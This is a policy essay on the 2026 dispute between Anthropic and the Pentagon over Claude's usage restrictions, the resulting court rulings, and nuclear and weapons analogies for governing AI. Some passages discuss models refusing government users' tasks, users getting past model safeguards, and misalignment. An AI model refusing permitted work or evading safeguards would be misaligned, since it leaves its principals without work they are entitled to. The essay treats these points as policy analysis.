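The supplier argument became a court case in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the contract terms were looser for military users than for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike.

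In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons without human involvement. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in either, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was mainly over who would decide how Claude could be used.

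On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company from military supply, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Its statement, which Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* reprints, points out that one threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. (In the same essay Ben Thompson, like Smith, argues from nuclear weapons that the state cannot tolerate such independence.)

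The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, an order the government later conceded had no basis in statute. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, the official whose memorandum justified the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

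The Pentagon's case rested on more than the refusal. Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter or disable its model during a military operation. He said the company had suggested at a December meeting that the military could phone for permission if it needed an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing media reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

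Anthropic defended its restriction on weapons on grounds of reliability. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says that the company has never tested Claude for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, and is not confident that the model would work safely in autonomous warfare. Amodei wrote to Michael that the limits came from knowledge of how the models fail and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

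### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. Both laws let the government exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", but they define it differently. The older law defines it as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a military system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function.

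On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation made under the older law. Lin wrote that the law is aimed at "covert acts or hacks", and Anthropic had stated its position on the contract openly. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, leaving only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found no reason to suspect the company of planning sabotage, and noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on the company's newer model, Mythos. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, but accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers.

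The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the 2018 law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He reasoned that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the foreign operation, he wrote, then left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

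The majority accepted that Anthropic's motives might be noble but considered them irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, but the Pentagon had still hired it and tried to expand the relationship. Because the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed, he concluded, "The nub of this dispute was contractual."

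Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute uses "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage", so Henderson read it as covering similarly underhand conduct, not a supplier openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to choose between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking the label. Frazier (2026) similarly objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority took key meanings from a dictionary, although Congress's own words describe different threats.

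The rulings are compatible on the statutes. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, and MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had already argued that the two designations were distinct actions. But the rulings conflict on free speech, because the courts looked at much the same events and disagreed about why the government acted.

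The majority has a point about software in war, because a supplier's good intentions don't help a commander whose system refuses a task. But its reading barely limits the government. Every software company shapes what its product will do, so if motive is irrelevant, it seems the government could designate any supplier after a disagreement. Anthropic makes this argument in its request for the full appeals court to rehear the case, filed on 13 October. It contends that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

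The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, so the exclusion under the 2018 law still stood while the request was pending. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

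### How far an AI company is like a tank maker

The supplier argument underlying the statutes is that a tank maker does not tell an army where to drive, so Anthropic should not tell the Pentagon what to do with Claude.

The rule about tanks has exceptions. In January 2023 Poland needed Berlin's permission to send its German-made Leopard 2 tanks to Ukraine, because Germany attaches conditions to the weapons it exports. That example supports the Pentagon as much as Anthropic, since an elected government set the limits. Starlink, the satellite internet service that one of Smith's readers mentions, is a closer precedent for limits set by a company. Its owner, SpaceX, said in 2023 that it had limited the Ukrainian army's ability to control drones with the service. SpaceX could do that because it was still running the satellites, whereas a tank maker has no ongoing service to switch off.

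Whether Anthropic is more like SpaceX or the tank maker depends on how the customer gets the model. The public version of Claude runs with safeguards that can intervene while someone is using it. In 2025 that version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Lin found it undisputed that once the military version is installed on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it, or see what the military asks it. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban on autonomous warfare. In this respect the installed model is like a delivered tank, which badly weakens Michael's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation.

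The Pentagon's stronger argument is about future models. When Anthropic trains a new Claude, it also decides what the model will be inclined to refuse, whereas upgrading a tank involves no such decision. Anthropic gave an assurance that it had no kill switch, but the appeals court answered that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). An army that depends on one supplier has to accept the new version's dispositions or keep using an old version while its rivals improve.

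The Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before they approve it, and they can turn it down. Tests would soon reveal that a model refuses common tasks. They are much less likely to reveal that it would refuse a rare task in a situation no tester imagined, so it's reasonable to worry about such refusals. But the same weakness in testing supports Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons, because tests may also fail to reveal that Claude would mistake a farmer for a soldier in a situation no one foresaw.

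Tank makers also warn their customers about limits, such as the steepest slope a vehicle can climb. Generals don't consider such a warning a veto, and a commander is still free to try a steeper slope. Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons was partly a warning of this kind, but it was also a prohibition. The Pentagon could fairly say that it is entitled to test Claude for a new use and accept the risk. Anthropic could reply that a targeting error might kill people who had not accepted that risk.

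Reliability explains less of the ban on mass surveillance. Anthropic did argue that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The second argument is a political judgment about the law, and a tank maker has no special authority to make one. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* objects to such "reverse regulation", in which companies set the terms on which public institutions may use a critical technology, although it accepts that these terms are generally legal and common. If the law has a gap, it is better for Congress to close it than for a company to do so with a contract term that the next supplier may not copy.

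So the supplier argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms, but not to punish the company for offering them. An army that dislikes a tank maker's conditions can buy from another maker. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this point in court. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Smith quotes at length, thinks that the military probably should not accept such terms, and that it should have cancelled the contract and said why. The government answers that cancelling its own contract would still leave Claude inside products that other contractors supply. That is a real problem, since Anthropic, like an engine maker, often supplied a component rather than the finished system. But it only justifies removing Claude from those products.

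A third option would be to compel the company to supply Claude. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* defends a supplier's right to follow its conscience until a law requires otherwise, but still considers using the Defense Production Act for this less bad than the supply-chain label. Governments have ordered factories to make tanks in wartime, but it is less clear that they can order a company to train a model with different dispositions, which is closer to demanding a new design than more of an existing product.

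### Neither a weapon nor a soldier

The two sides in the dispute often seem to be describing different things. The Pentagon wanted a tool that does whatever its lawful owner decides, and it was alarmed that Claude might balk like a reluctant recruit. Anthropic sold a product, but Amodei describes it in terms no one would use for a tank. As the D.C. Circuit notes, he writes of training that gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality".

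The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof had already examined this difficulty in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018). The paper focuses on weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, one of the uses the appeals court imagined for Claude. Lawyers have two obvious categories for such a machine, and Crootof argues that neither fits.

If a machine is classed as a weapon, the law determines whether it may be used at all and then holds its users responsible. This works for a rifle, which does nothing until someone fires it, but less well for a machine that chooses a target its commander did not foresee, because the category does not account for the machine's ability to act independently.

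If an autonomous system is treated as a combatant, that capacity is central. Soldiers must distinguish civilians from enemies and refuse plainly criminal orders, and a court can try them if they don't. But no court can punish a machine, and treating it as a soldier would exaggerate its independence and might excuse the people who built and deployed it. Crootof finds similar faults in comparisons with child soldiers and animals used in war. She also objects that all four analogies make people imagine a single body on a battlefield, while an autonomous system may be software spread across many devices.

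Crootof concludes that stretching old categories will not be enough and that states need new law for these weapons. This is more useful than another analogy because it addresses the questions the categories were supposed to answer, such as whether a military model should ever refuse an order and, if so, who decides which ones. Calling Claude a weapon suggests that it should never refuse, while calling it a soldier suggests it sometimes must. A government could instead write down when the model should refuse, test whether it does, and name the officer responsible for the result.

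### What Congress might do instead

Under the ownership argument, the government would control frontier AI, or at least keep a register of its users. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress that take a different approach. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

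The proposals differ in how much they require. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

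These plans resemble the Pentagon's process for buying tanks more than the laws on owning them. The military tests a new vehicle before accepting it and stations its own inspectors in contractors' factories. The bills would apply similar scrutiny to models that a company plans to sell to the public. They focus on developers, which makes sense because a few companies build the most capable AI models and a great many people use them. The bills would do less about models whose weights are already public.

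The executive branch has meanwhile tried a control from the arms trade. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export-control law, which normally governs the transfer of a technology, not its use. An official can inspect a tank when it is shipped across a border, but a foreign engineer can use a model from a desk in California, with no shipment to inspect.

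The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Here the comparison with tanks works against the supplier argument. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a company that builds military equipment is generally not liable for a faulty design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. A tank maker can leave decisions about use to the army partly because the army also takes on much of the responsibility. If Congress makes AI developers pay for harm their models cause after the sale, developers will have a strong reason to restrict how customers, including the military, use those models.

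## Nuclear weapons as a measure of how dangerous AI is

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons are usually thinking about how many people could die, while those who compare it to a tank are mostly asking who should be allowed to have it. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) writes that the nuclear analogy appears to have won out over at least fifty others, and that officials, policy analysts and journalists now use it everywhere.

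People compare AI to nuclear weapons to make three different claims. The priority claim is that governments should treat the danger from AI as seriously as the danger of nuclear war. The harm claim is that AI could do as much damage as nuclear weapons, or more. The mechanism claim is that AI does damage in much the same way as a bomb, so controls designed for bombs would also work for AI.

### Priority, harm and mechanism

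The best-known version of the priority claim is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. They declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

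Those two examples show that the priority claim does not imply the mechanism claim, because a danger can be on the same list of priorities as a nuclear bomb without working like one. A virus copies itself from person to person without anybody deciding that it should, while a nuclear bomb goes off once, normally because somebody ordered it.

The priority claim does not require equal harm either, because a government choosing its priorities also has to consider how likely each danger is and how much its efforts would reduce it. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' estimates implied more expected deaths from nuclear weapons than from AI, while the specialists' estimates implied the reverse. Members of either group could have signed the 2023 sentence without contradicting their forecasts.

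Elon Musk said in March 2018 that the danger of AI was much greater than that of nuclear warheads. Noah Smith reports on Noahpinion that many people in the industry expect AI to become more powerful than all nuclear weapons put together. Stratechery quotes Amodei telling Bloomberg in January 2026 that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Taken literally, that comparison is slightly off. Companies use chips to train and run AI models, so a chip is more like a centrifuge for enriching uranium than a warhead.

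AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons without causing harm in the same way. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, more than a hundred times as many as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but vaccines and masks, which help protect people against influenza, don't protect them against a bomb.

Amodei makes the harm claim but rejects much of the mechanism claim. *The Adolescence of Technology* quotes a warning that the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about 25 years earlier. Joy pointed out that building nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and feared that newer technologies would let individuals and small groups cause destruction on that scale. On this view, AI is especially dangerous because it differs from nuclear weapons in how many people could use it to do such harm.

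### Ben Thompson's argument about private control

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, drew a political conclusion from the harm claim on 2 March 2026, three days after the Pentagon announced that it would exclude Anthropic from military supply. He took Amodei's remark about North Korea literally and asked what would follow from it. His argument in Stratechery has roughly these steps:

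1. Nuclear weapons limit what other states can do to their owner. The United States can bomb Iran, but it cannot safely bomb North Korea.
2. AI is on course to matter at least as much as nuclear weapons.
3. A company that kept the final say over such AI would have a power base that might rival the US military.
4. No state will tolerate an independent power of that kind, whatever its laws say, because laws ultimately depend on force.
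5. So the company must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove its head.

Thompson accepts that current models are not powerful enough to rival the military. His conclusion is about what will happen if they become so.

He also presents it as a prediction, not an endorsement. In an interview that week, republished as The a16z Show's *Ben Thompson* (2026), he said that the essay was "not a normative article" and that he regretted not saying so in it. When he called an independent AI company intolerable, he meant intolerable to those with power. Readers had disagreed about what he was endorsing. Gruber (2026) notes that the journalist Nilay Patel saw a case for fascism in the essay, while Gruber himself saw a case against rule by corporations.

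The essay partly supports Gruber's reading, because Thompson writes that he would rather the US government held such power than Amodei did. But the five steps don't depend on that preference. Someone who thinks the government behaved outrageously can still expect it to behave that way again, so arguing that the government had no right to do so doesn't answer Thompson.

Thompson applies the same reasoning to foreign governments. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China, and TSMC makes the most advanced ones in Taiwan. If AI is as important as nuclear weapons and China cannot have it, Thompson argues, China's best move may be to destroy TSMC's factories so that nobody can have it. He would therefore let China buy some chips, although he admits that this would help China develop military AI sooner. If Amodei is right about how important AI is, that complicates his chip policy as well as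 his company's independence.

In the interview, Thompson named two differences between AI and nuclear weapons. The first is that nuclear weapons are easier to control than software, because states can track and intercept the material for a bomb. The second is that governments paid for the bomb, while private customers pay for AI. Thompson compared AI companies to the early Intel, whose co-founder Bob Noyce was willing to sell chips to the government but refused to design them for it. Noyce saw that only the much larger civilian market could pay for rapid improvement. AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on equipment, while their government contracts are worth a few billion at most.

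The difference in funding makes a complete government takeover less likely, because a government that cut off the other customers would lose most of the money that keeps its AI ahead. It doesn't make supervision less likely, since a state could let a company sell to everyone and still insist on the final say over military use.

### Objections to Thompson's argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues against comparing AI to a weapon in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, published nine days after Thompson's essay. He points out that AI has thousands of uses, unlike a nuclear bomb, and thinks it is more like industrialisation. The Industrial Revolution also changed the balance of power and led to aerial bombardment, chemical weapons and eventually the nuclear bomb. Patel argues that Thompson's logic would have entitled governments to seize any factory and destroy any manufacturer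 that refused their terms. Free societies instead restricted particular weapons and dangerous uses, and Patel wants the same for AI.

This objection is strong against anyone who infers from the bomb that the state should own AI, but weaker against Thompson's prediction. In 1942 the US government ordered carmakers to stop making civilian cars so that their factories could produce for the war. Even in a free society, then, industry's independence depended on how urgently the state needed it. Restricting particular uses also works best when the law can act after the first offence, and punishing whoever released an engineered virus would not end the epidemic.

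Patel also doubts that a single company will control the technology, and expects many to remain competitive. If the Pentagon dislikes Anthropic's terms, it can turn to several competitors, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day the government broke with Anthropic. Patel concedes that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and no one could overcome its lead, it should not be a private company.

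Competition among AI companies is a good answer to the argument that the government must take over Anthropic to get the AI it needs, but it only partly answers the fear of private power. A government would hardly feel safer if five companies, rather than one, had nuclear bombs. Smith makes this point on Noahpinion, where he imagines a few company heads ruling as warlords, each with an AI that no government could resist. Competition would solve this problem only if the companies kept one another in check and the state remained stronger than any alliance of them.

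Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, objects to the argument that AI's power justifies government control. In *Clawed*, his Hyperdimensional essay on the dispute, he defends private property by asking readers to imagine the military demanding everyone's Google search data and threatening to label Google a supply-chain risk if it refused. Ball argues that if the government can punish a company for declining to sell on the government's terms, the company's property is no longer really private.

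Thompson could reply that property rights exist only as long as the people with force respect them, and he says almost exactly that in the interview. So far the two are answering different questions, because Ball is describing how a republic should behave and Thompson how a threatened state will behave. But Ball also gives a practical reason for restraint. If Washington might ruin AI companies, investors will charge them more for capital and foreign customers will look for other suppliers, so a state that wants the best AI would be damaging its own supply. Patel adds that once AI is part of every product, a technology company forced to choose between its AI supplier and a small Pentagon contract might give up the contract.

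These drawbacks make a government less likely to destroy a leading company, but they may not prevent it. Governments sometimes act against their own interests, and as Patel observes, a president can put pressure on a company in quieter ways, such as through power-station permits or antitrust cases.

Another objection is that the history of the bomb offers no example of the conflict Thompson predicts, because no private company ever developed a nuclear weapon on its own. a16z's *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* remarks that people took the government's control of the bomb so completely for granted that it sounds strange even to mention it. They probably did so because the government had paid for and run the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the bomb.

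Congress put that control into law after the war. In 1945 the War Department supported a bill that would have given military officers a large role in atomic energy. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it, and Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a civilian commission ownership of the material for bombs and the plants that produced it. Another act in 1954 let private companies run nuclear power stations under licence. The precedent therefore includes public debate and legislation, and it left room for a private industry.

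This history shows that a government can take control without threatening to destroy anyone. It doesn't refute Thompson, since a company that obeyed such a law would have accepted the subordinate position he describes. Thompson also wants Congress to act, at least on surveillance, and Gruber complains that Congress was absent from the dispute. Ball is gloomier in Hyperdimensional. He agrees that legislation is the proper way to make policy, but thinks American politicians now treat it as a distant hope and use whatever other power is available.

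Finally, Patel agrees that leaving such a technology to private companies is alarming, but denies that it would be safer with the Pentagon or the White House. "Nobody is qualified to steward the development of superintelligence," he writes, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

His example is surveillance. He estimates that the United States has 100 million security cameras, and that an AI model could examine a frame from each of them every ten seconds for about $30 billion a year. He expects the price to fall about tenfold each year. Whether or not it falls that fast, sole possession of the best AI could greatly increase a government's everyday power over its citizens. Sole possession of nuclear weapons adds little to that power, because a government can't use them to read people's messages or track who attends a protest. Anyone who cites the bomb to argue for state ownership of AI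 therefore has to explain what would protect the public from the state.

### Derek Thompson's question to Anthropic

In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, an interview published on 27 March 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson asked Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, why private firms should be allowed to build AI for profit if it is like nuclear weapons. Thompson observed that people compare AI to nuclear weapons when they want export controls, government attention or international cooperation, but that the comparison also clearly suggests private companies should not control the technology. "So why does the analogy apply almost everywhere except here?" he asked.

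Clark answered that AI is like "a factory that produces cars, micro scooters, animals, and nuclear weapons." He said society has to decide how to govern the factory and which of its products people may have. As an example, he described how Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons, to test its models' understanding of nuclear technology. Anthropic used the results to build tests and safeguards. Clark thinks companies should identify the abilities that shouldn't be on the open market and work with the government to remove them, as most of the industry is now trying to do for biological weapons.

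Derek Thompson took this to mean that the nuclear analogy holds only for the parts of AI that resemble nuclear weapons, not those that help people with spreadsheets. Clark largely agreed, but raised the harder case of abilities that are too dangerous to release to everyone and too valuable to discard, such as those that could greatly speed up biological research. He wants companies, governments and universities to work out who should have access to them.

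This is a good argument against taking all AI out of private hands, but it doesn't settle who should run the factory. If a real factory could make scooters and nuclear weapons on the same day, no government would let its owner decide which products were inappropriate.

The nearest nuclear equivalent to AI is a uranium enrichment plant, where similar centrifuges can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. A private company may run one in the United States, but it needs a federal licence. Anthropic tested its models for nuclear risks voluntarily, and a company that skipped such tests would not lose permission to operate. A model's safeguards are also less secure than a limit on what a plant produces, because the dangerous knowledge may still be in the model. Amodei concedes that a determined user can get past any model's training.

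Anthropic has made a similar comparison in a safety plan quoted by Dwarkesh Patel. The plan suggests that the right model for governing the most advanced AI may be "closer to nuclear energy or financial regulation" than to the current rules for software. This comparison would have been a more consistent answer to Derek Thompson, because private companies run nuclear power stations and banks, and the state can shut down either. Patel dislikes the idea because he expects officials to abuse terms as vague as "autonomy risk" to punish models that refuse their orders.

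Using the nuclear comparison for one purpose and rejecting it for another can be consistent. The reason for keeping bombs from North Korea is that its government is hostile, which does not apply to an American company that answers to American courts. The reason for keeping them from private companies is that nobody should have the power to defy the state. Amodei can accept the comparison for exports and reject it for ownership, but he then has to explain why Anthropic's AI would not give the company that power. Clark's answer does not address this.

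### How a detonation differs from a release

A president who orders a nuclear strike makes one decision with a largely predictable result. In the United States the president alone has the authority to give that order, and Gibbons notes that the weapons could kill multitudes within half an hour. She compares the president with people such as Altman and Amodei, who make far-reaching decisions about releasing AI models. Their decisions could also contribute to harming millions of people, but "downstream", when other people use the models maliciously.

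In the simplest case, the expected number of mass-casualty attacks in a year is the product of four numbers:

attacks = users × share who want to commit one × share of those who get past the safeguards × share of those who then succeed

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has 100 million users and one in a million wants to commit mass murder. One in ten of those 100 people gets past the safeguards, and one in a thousand of those who do succeeds. The expected number is 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century. If a better model triples the success rate of those who get past the safeguards, the expected rate rises to one every 33 years. If somebody also publishes a reliable way around the safeguards that all 100 would-be attackers can use, it rises to one every three or four years.

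Nobody in this example orders an attack on behalf of a state, and the company may not learn which users were dangerous until it is too late. But the company can improve the safeguards, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, as long as it has not published the weights. Others can make it harder for an attack to succeed. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied sequences from the 1918 influenza virus, and he wants the law to require such companies to screen orders. Screening would also help against attackers who did not use AI.

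Safeguards also cost money. Anthropic runs separate programs that detect and block dangerous biological answers, and for some models these account for nearly 5% of the cost of serving users. Amodei worries that competitors will save that money by leaving them out. The most careless of several companies may then determine how safe everyone is, a problem that doesn't arise with an order to launch nuclear weapons.

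Launching nuclear weapons takes more than pressing a button, because other people have to carry out the order or pass on the warning that prompts it. Patel recalls Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. A model that refuses to help design a virus is a somewhat similar check on a user who has decided to cause harm. But a user can ask the same model a thousand times in different words, and a method that gets past the refusal once may work on every copy of the model.

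Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy useful for showing the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans are uncomfortable with the current arrangement, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to their use. She sees a similar concern about the heads of AI companies.

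A second signature would probably help less with AI, however. An official with a veto over a nuclear launch can judge the order, since everyone knows roughly what the weapons will do. A board that votes on releasing a model does not know what millions of users will do with it, so even sensible, well-meaning members could make a disastrous decision. They need evidence about the model and enough independence to delay the release when that evidence is poor.

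Presidential authority over nuclear launches also complicates the case for giving the government control of AI. Ben Thompson quotes the weapons manufacturer Palmer Luckey, who argues that elected leaders, not executives, should control military technology. But one elected leader, the president, can launch nuclear weapons without asking Congress, so Ball's warning that government control is not the same as democratic control applies especially well here.

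The four numbers above don't help estimate the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own, because neither a leader's order nor a malicious user would be the cause.

### The Manhattan Project and nuclear winter

The mechanism claim also influences how governments think about developing AI. Gibbons cites two cases of officials presenting AI as a new Manhattan Project. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting policy, and that the US government needs to create space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

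The Manhattan Project had one customer, operated in secret and had a clear definition of success. AI companies compete with one another and sell each new model to the public, and no single test will show that they have finished. A government that treats AI development as another Manhattan Project may focus too much on developing advanced AI first and too little on what happens after each release.

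The Manhattan Project also shows that a programme begun as a race can outlive the threat that justified it. The United States started the project partly out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. This history doesn't show that China is not racing today, but a government that starts such a programme should keep checking what its rival is doing.

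Nuclear comparisons can also be falsely comforting. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that people turn to history when they are uncertain and often choose stories with a reassuring but unstated ending. For the nuclear arms race, that ending is that governments managed it and the West won the Cold War. One of Ben Thompson's interviewers stated it openly, saying that with nuclear weapons "we got the good ending". It is too early to be sure of that, because the decades without nuclear war are compatible with a substantial yearly risk. A good outcome with nuclear weapons also would not guarantee one with AI.

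*Today's AI Threat* (2024), an essay from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, suggests comparing AI to nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, cooling the climate and causing harvests to fail, even in countries that no bomb had hit. The essay treats AI as a similar disturbance to global systems, with complex and uncertain effects. It warns that comparing AI to the immediate effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. Its examples of current harm include disinformation, political polarisation through social media, and fake images and recordings that make people doubt what is real.

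Nuclear winter is a better comparison than nuclear war for AI harms that build up through many connected systems. It draws attention to people far from the original cause, and to the possibility that a society will be badly damaged without any single catastrophe. But a nuclear winter still begins with a war, and scientists can simulate how much sunlight a given amount of smoke would block. Nobody has a comparable model of how much disinformation it would take to make a democracy fail. Nuclear winter is also a worse comparison than nuclear war for an engineered pandemic, which could do most of its damage within months.

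### What direct evidence leaves of the comparison

In July 1945, Manhattan Project scientists exploded a test bomb in New Mexico and measured a blast equal to roughly 20,000 tonnes of TNT. After that, people could judge how much damage one bomb could do without relying on an analogy. Nobody can test an AI-assisted plague that way, so the direct evidence comes from measuring individual abilities that an attacker would need.

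Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. By January 2026 Amodei believed that, without safeguards, models were approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no special training in biology, through the whole process of making a biological weapon. Models have improved considerably since then, so the 2025 figures may well understate what current models could do without safeguards.

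These measurements are a much better reason for concern than any resemblance to a bomb, but they don't show how likely an attacker is to succeed. The figures Amodei cites don't include the starting chance of success, and tripling a 1% chance gives 3%, while tripling a 30% chance gives 90%. The figures also cover only parts of the process, so an attacker who becomes much better at one step may still fail at the next.

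Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that few people may want to use this ability. Many violent people lack the patience for a project lasting months, and a contagious disease could infect the attacker and is hard to aim at chosen victims. He would bet that an attack won't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible. But he notes that some terrorists are patient, and that even if the motive is rare, one attacker is enough. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was organised and willing enough to release nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 14 people. Amodei thinks that such attackers lacked the ability to make contagious weapons, and that AI could remove this obstacle.

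The evidence therefore supports the harm claim for at least one route, an attack with an engineered virus. Such an attack could kill as many people as a nuclear war, and AI models appear to make it easier. A natural pandemic is a better comparison than a bomb here, because it spreads the way an engineered virus would and doctors have experience fighting it. The evidence that AI could give a company the power to defy a state is much weaker, as Ben Thompson's own remark about current models implies.

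The priority claim needs less support than either of these. It requires only that the danger is plausible and very large, and that work done now could reduce it. Anthropic's results go a fair way towards meeting that standard for biological weapons. A government that wants to judge the urgency could learn more from trials in which beginners attempt harmless versions of the laboratory work, with and without an AI model. If those trials reported how often each group completed the whole sequence, they would show the success rate without AI, which a figure such as a doubling or tripling leaves out.

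## Nuclear arms control as a model for governing AI

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, only nine have them. Many people now think the spread of advanced AI is inevitable, as the spread of nuclear weapons once seemed. This raises the questions of what limited the spread of nuclear weapons and whether governments could do the same with AI.

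### How governments limited the spread of the bomb

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the form a bomb uses, makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and weapons designers want it to make up about 90%. A country typically runs thousands of centrifuges for months to reach that level. Plutonium comes from a reactor, and a reprocessing plant then separates it from the spent fuel. Both routes require big, expensive facilities, so other governments know what to look for.

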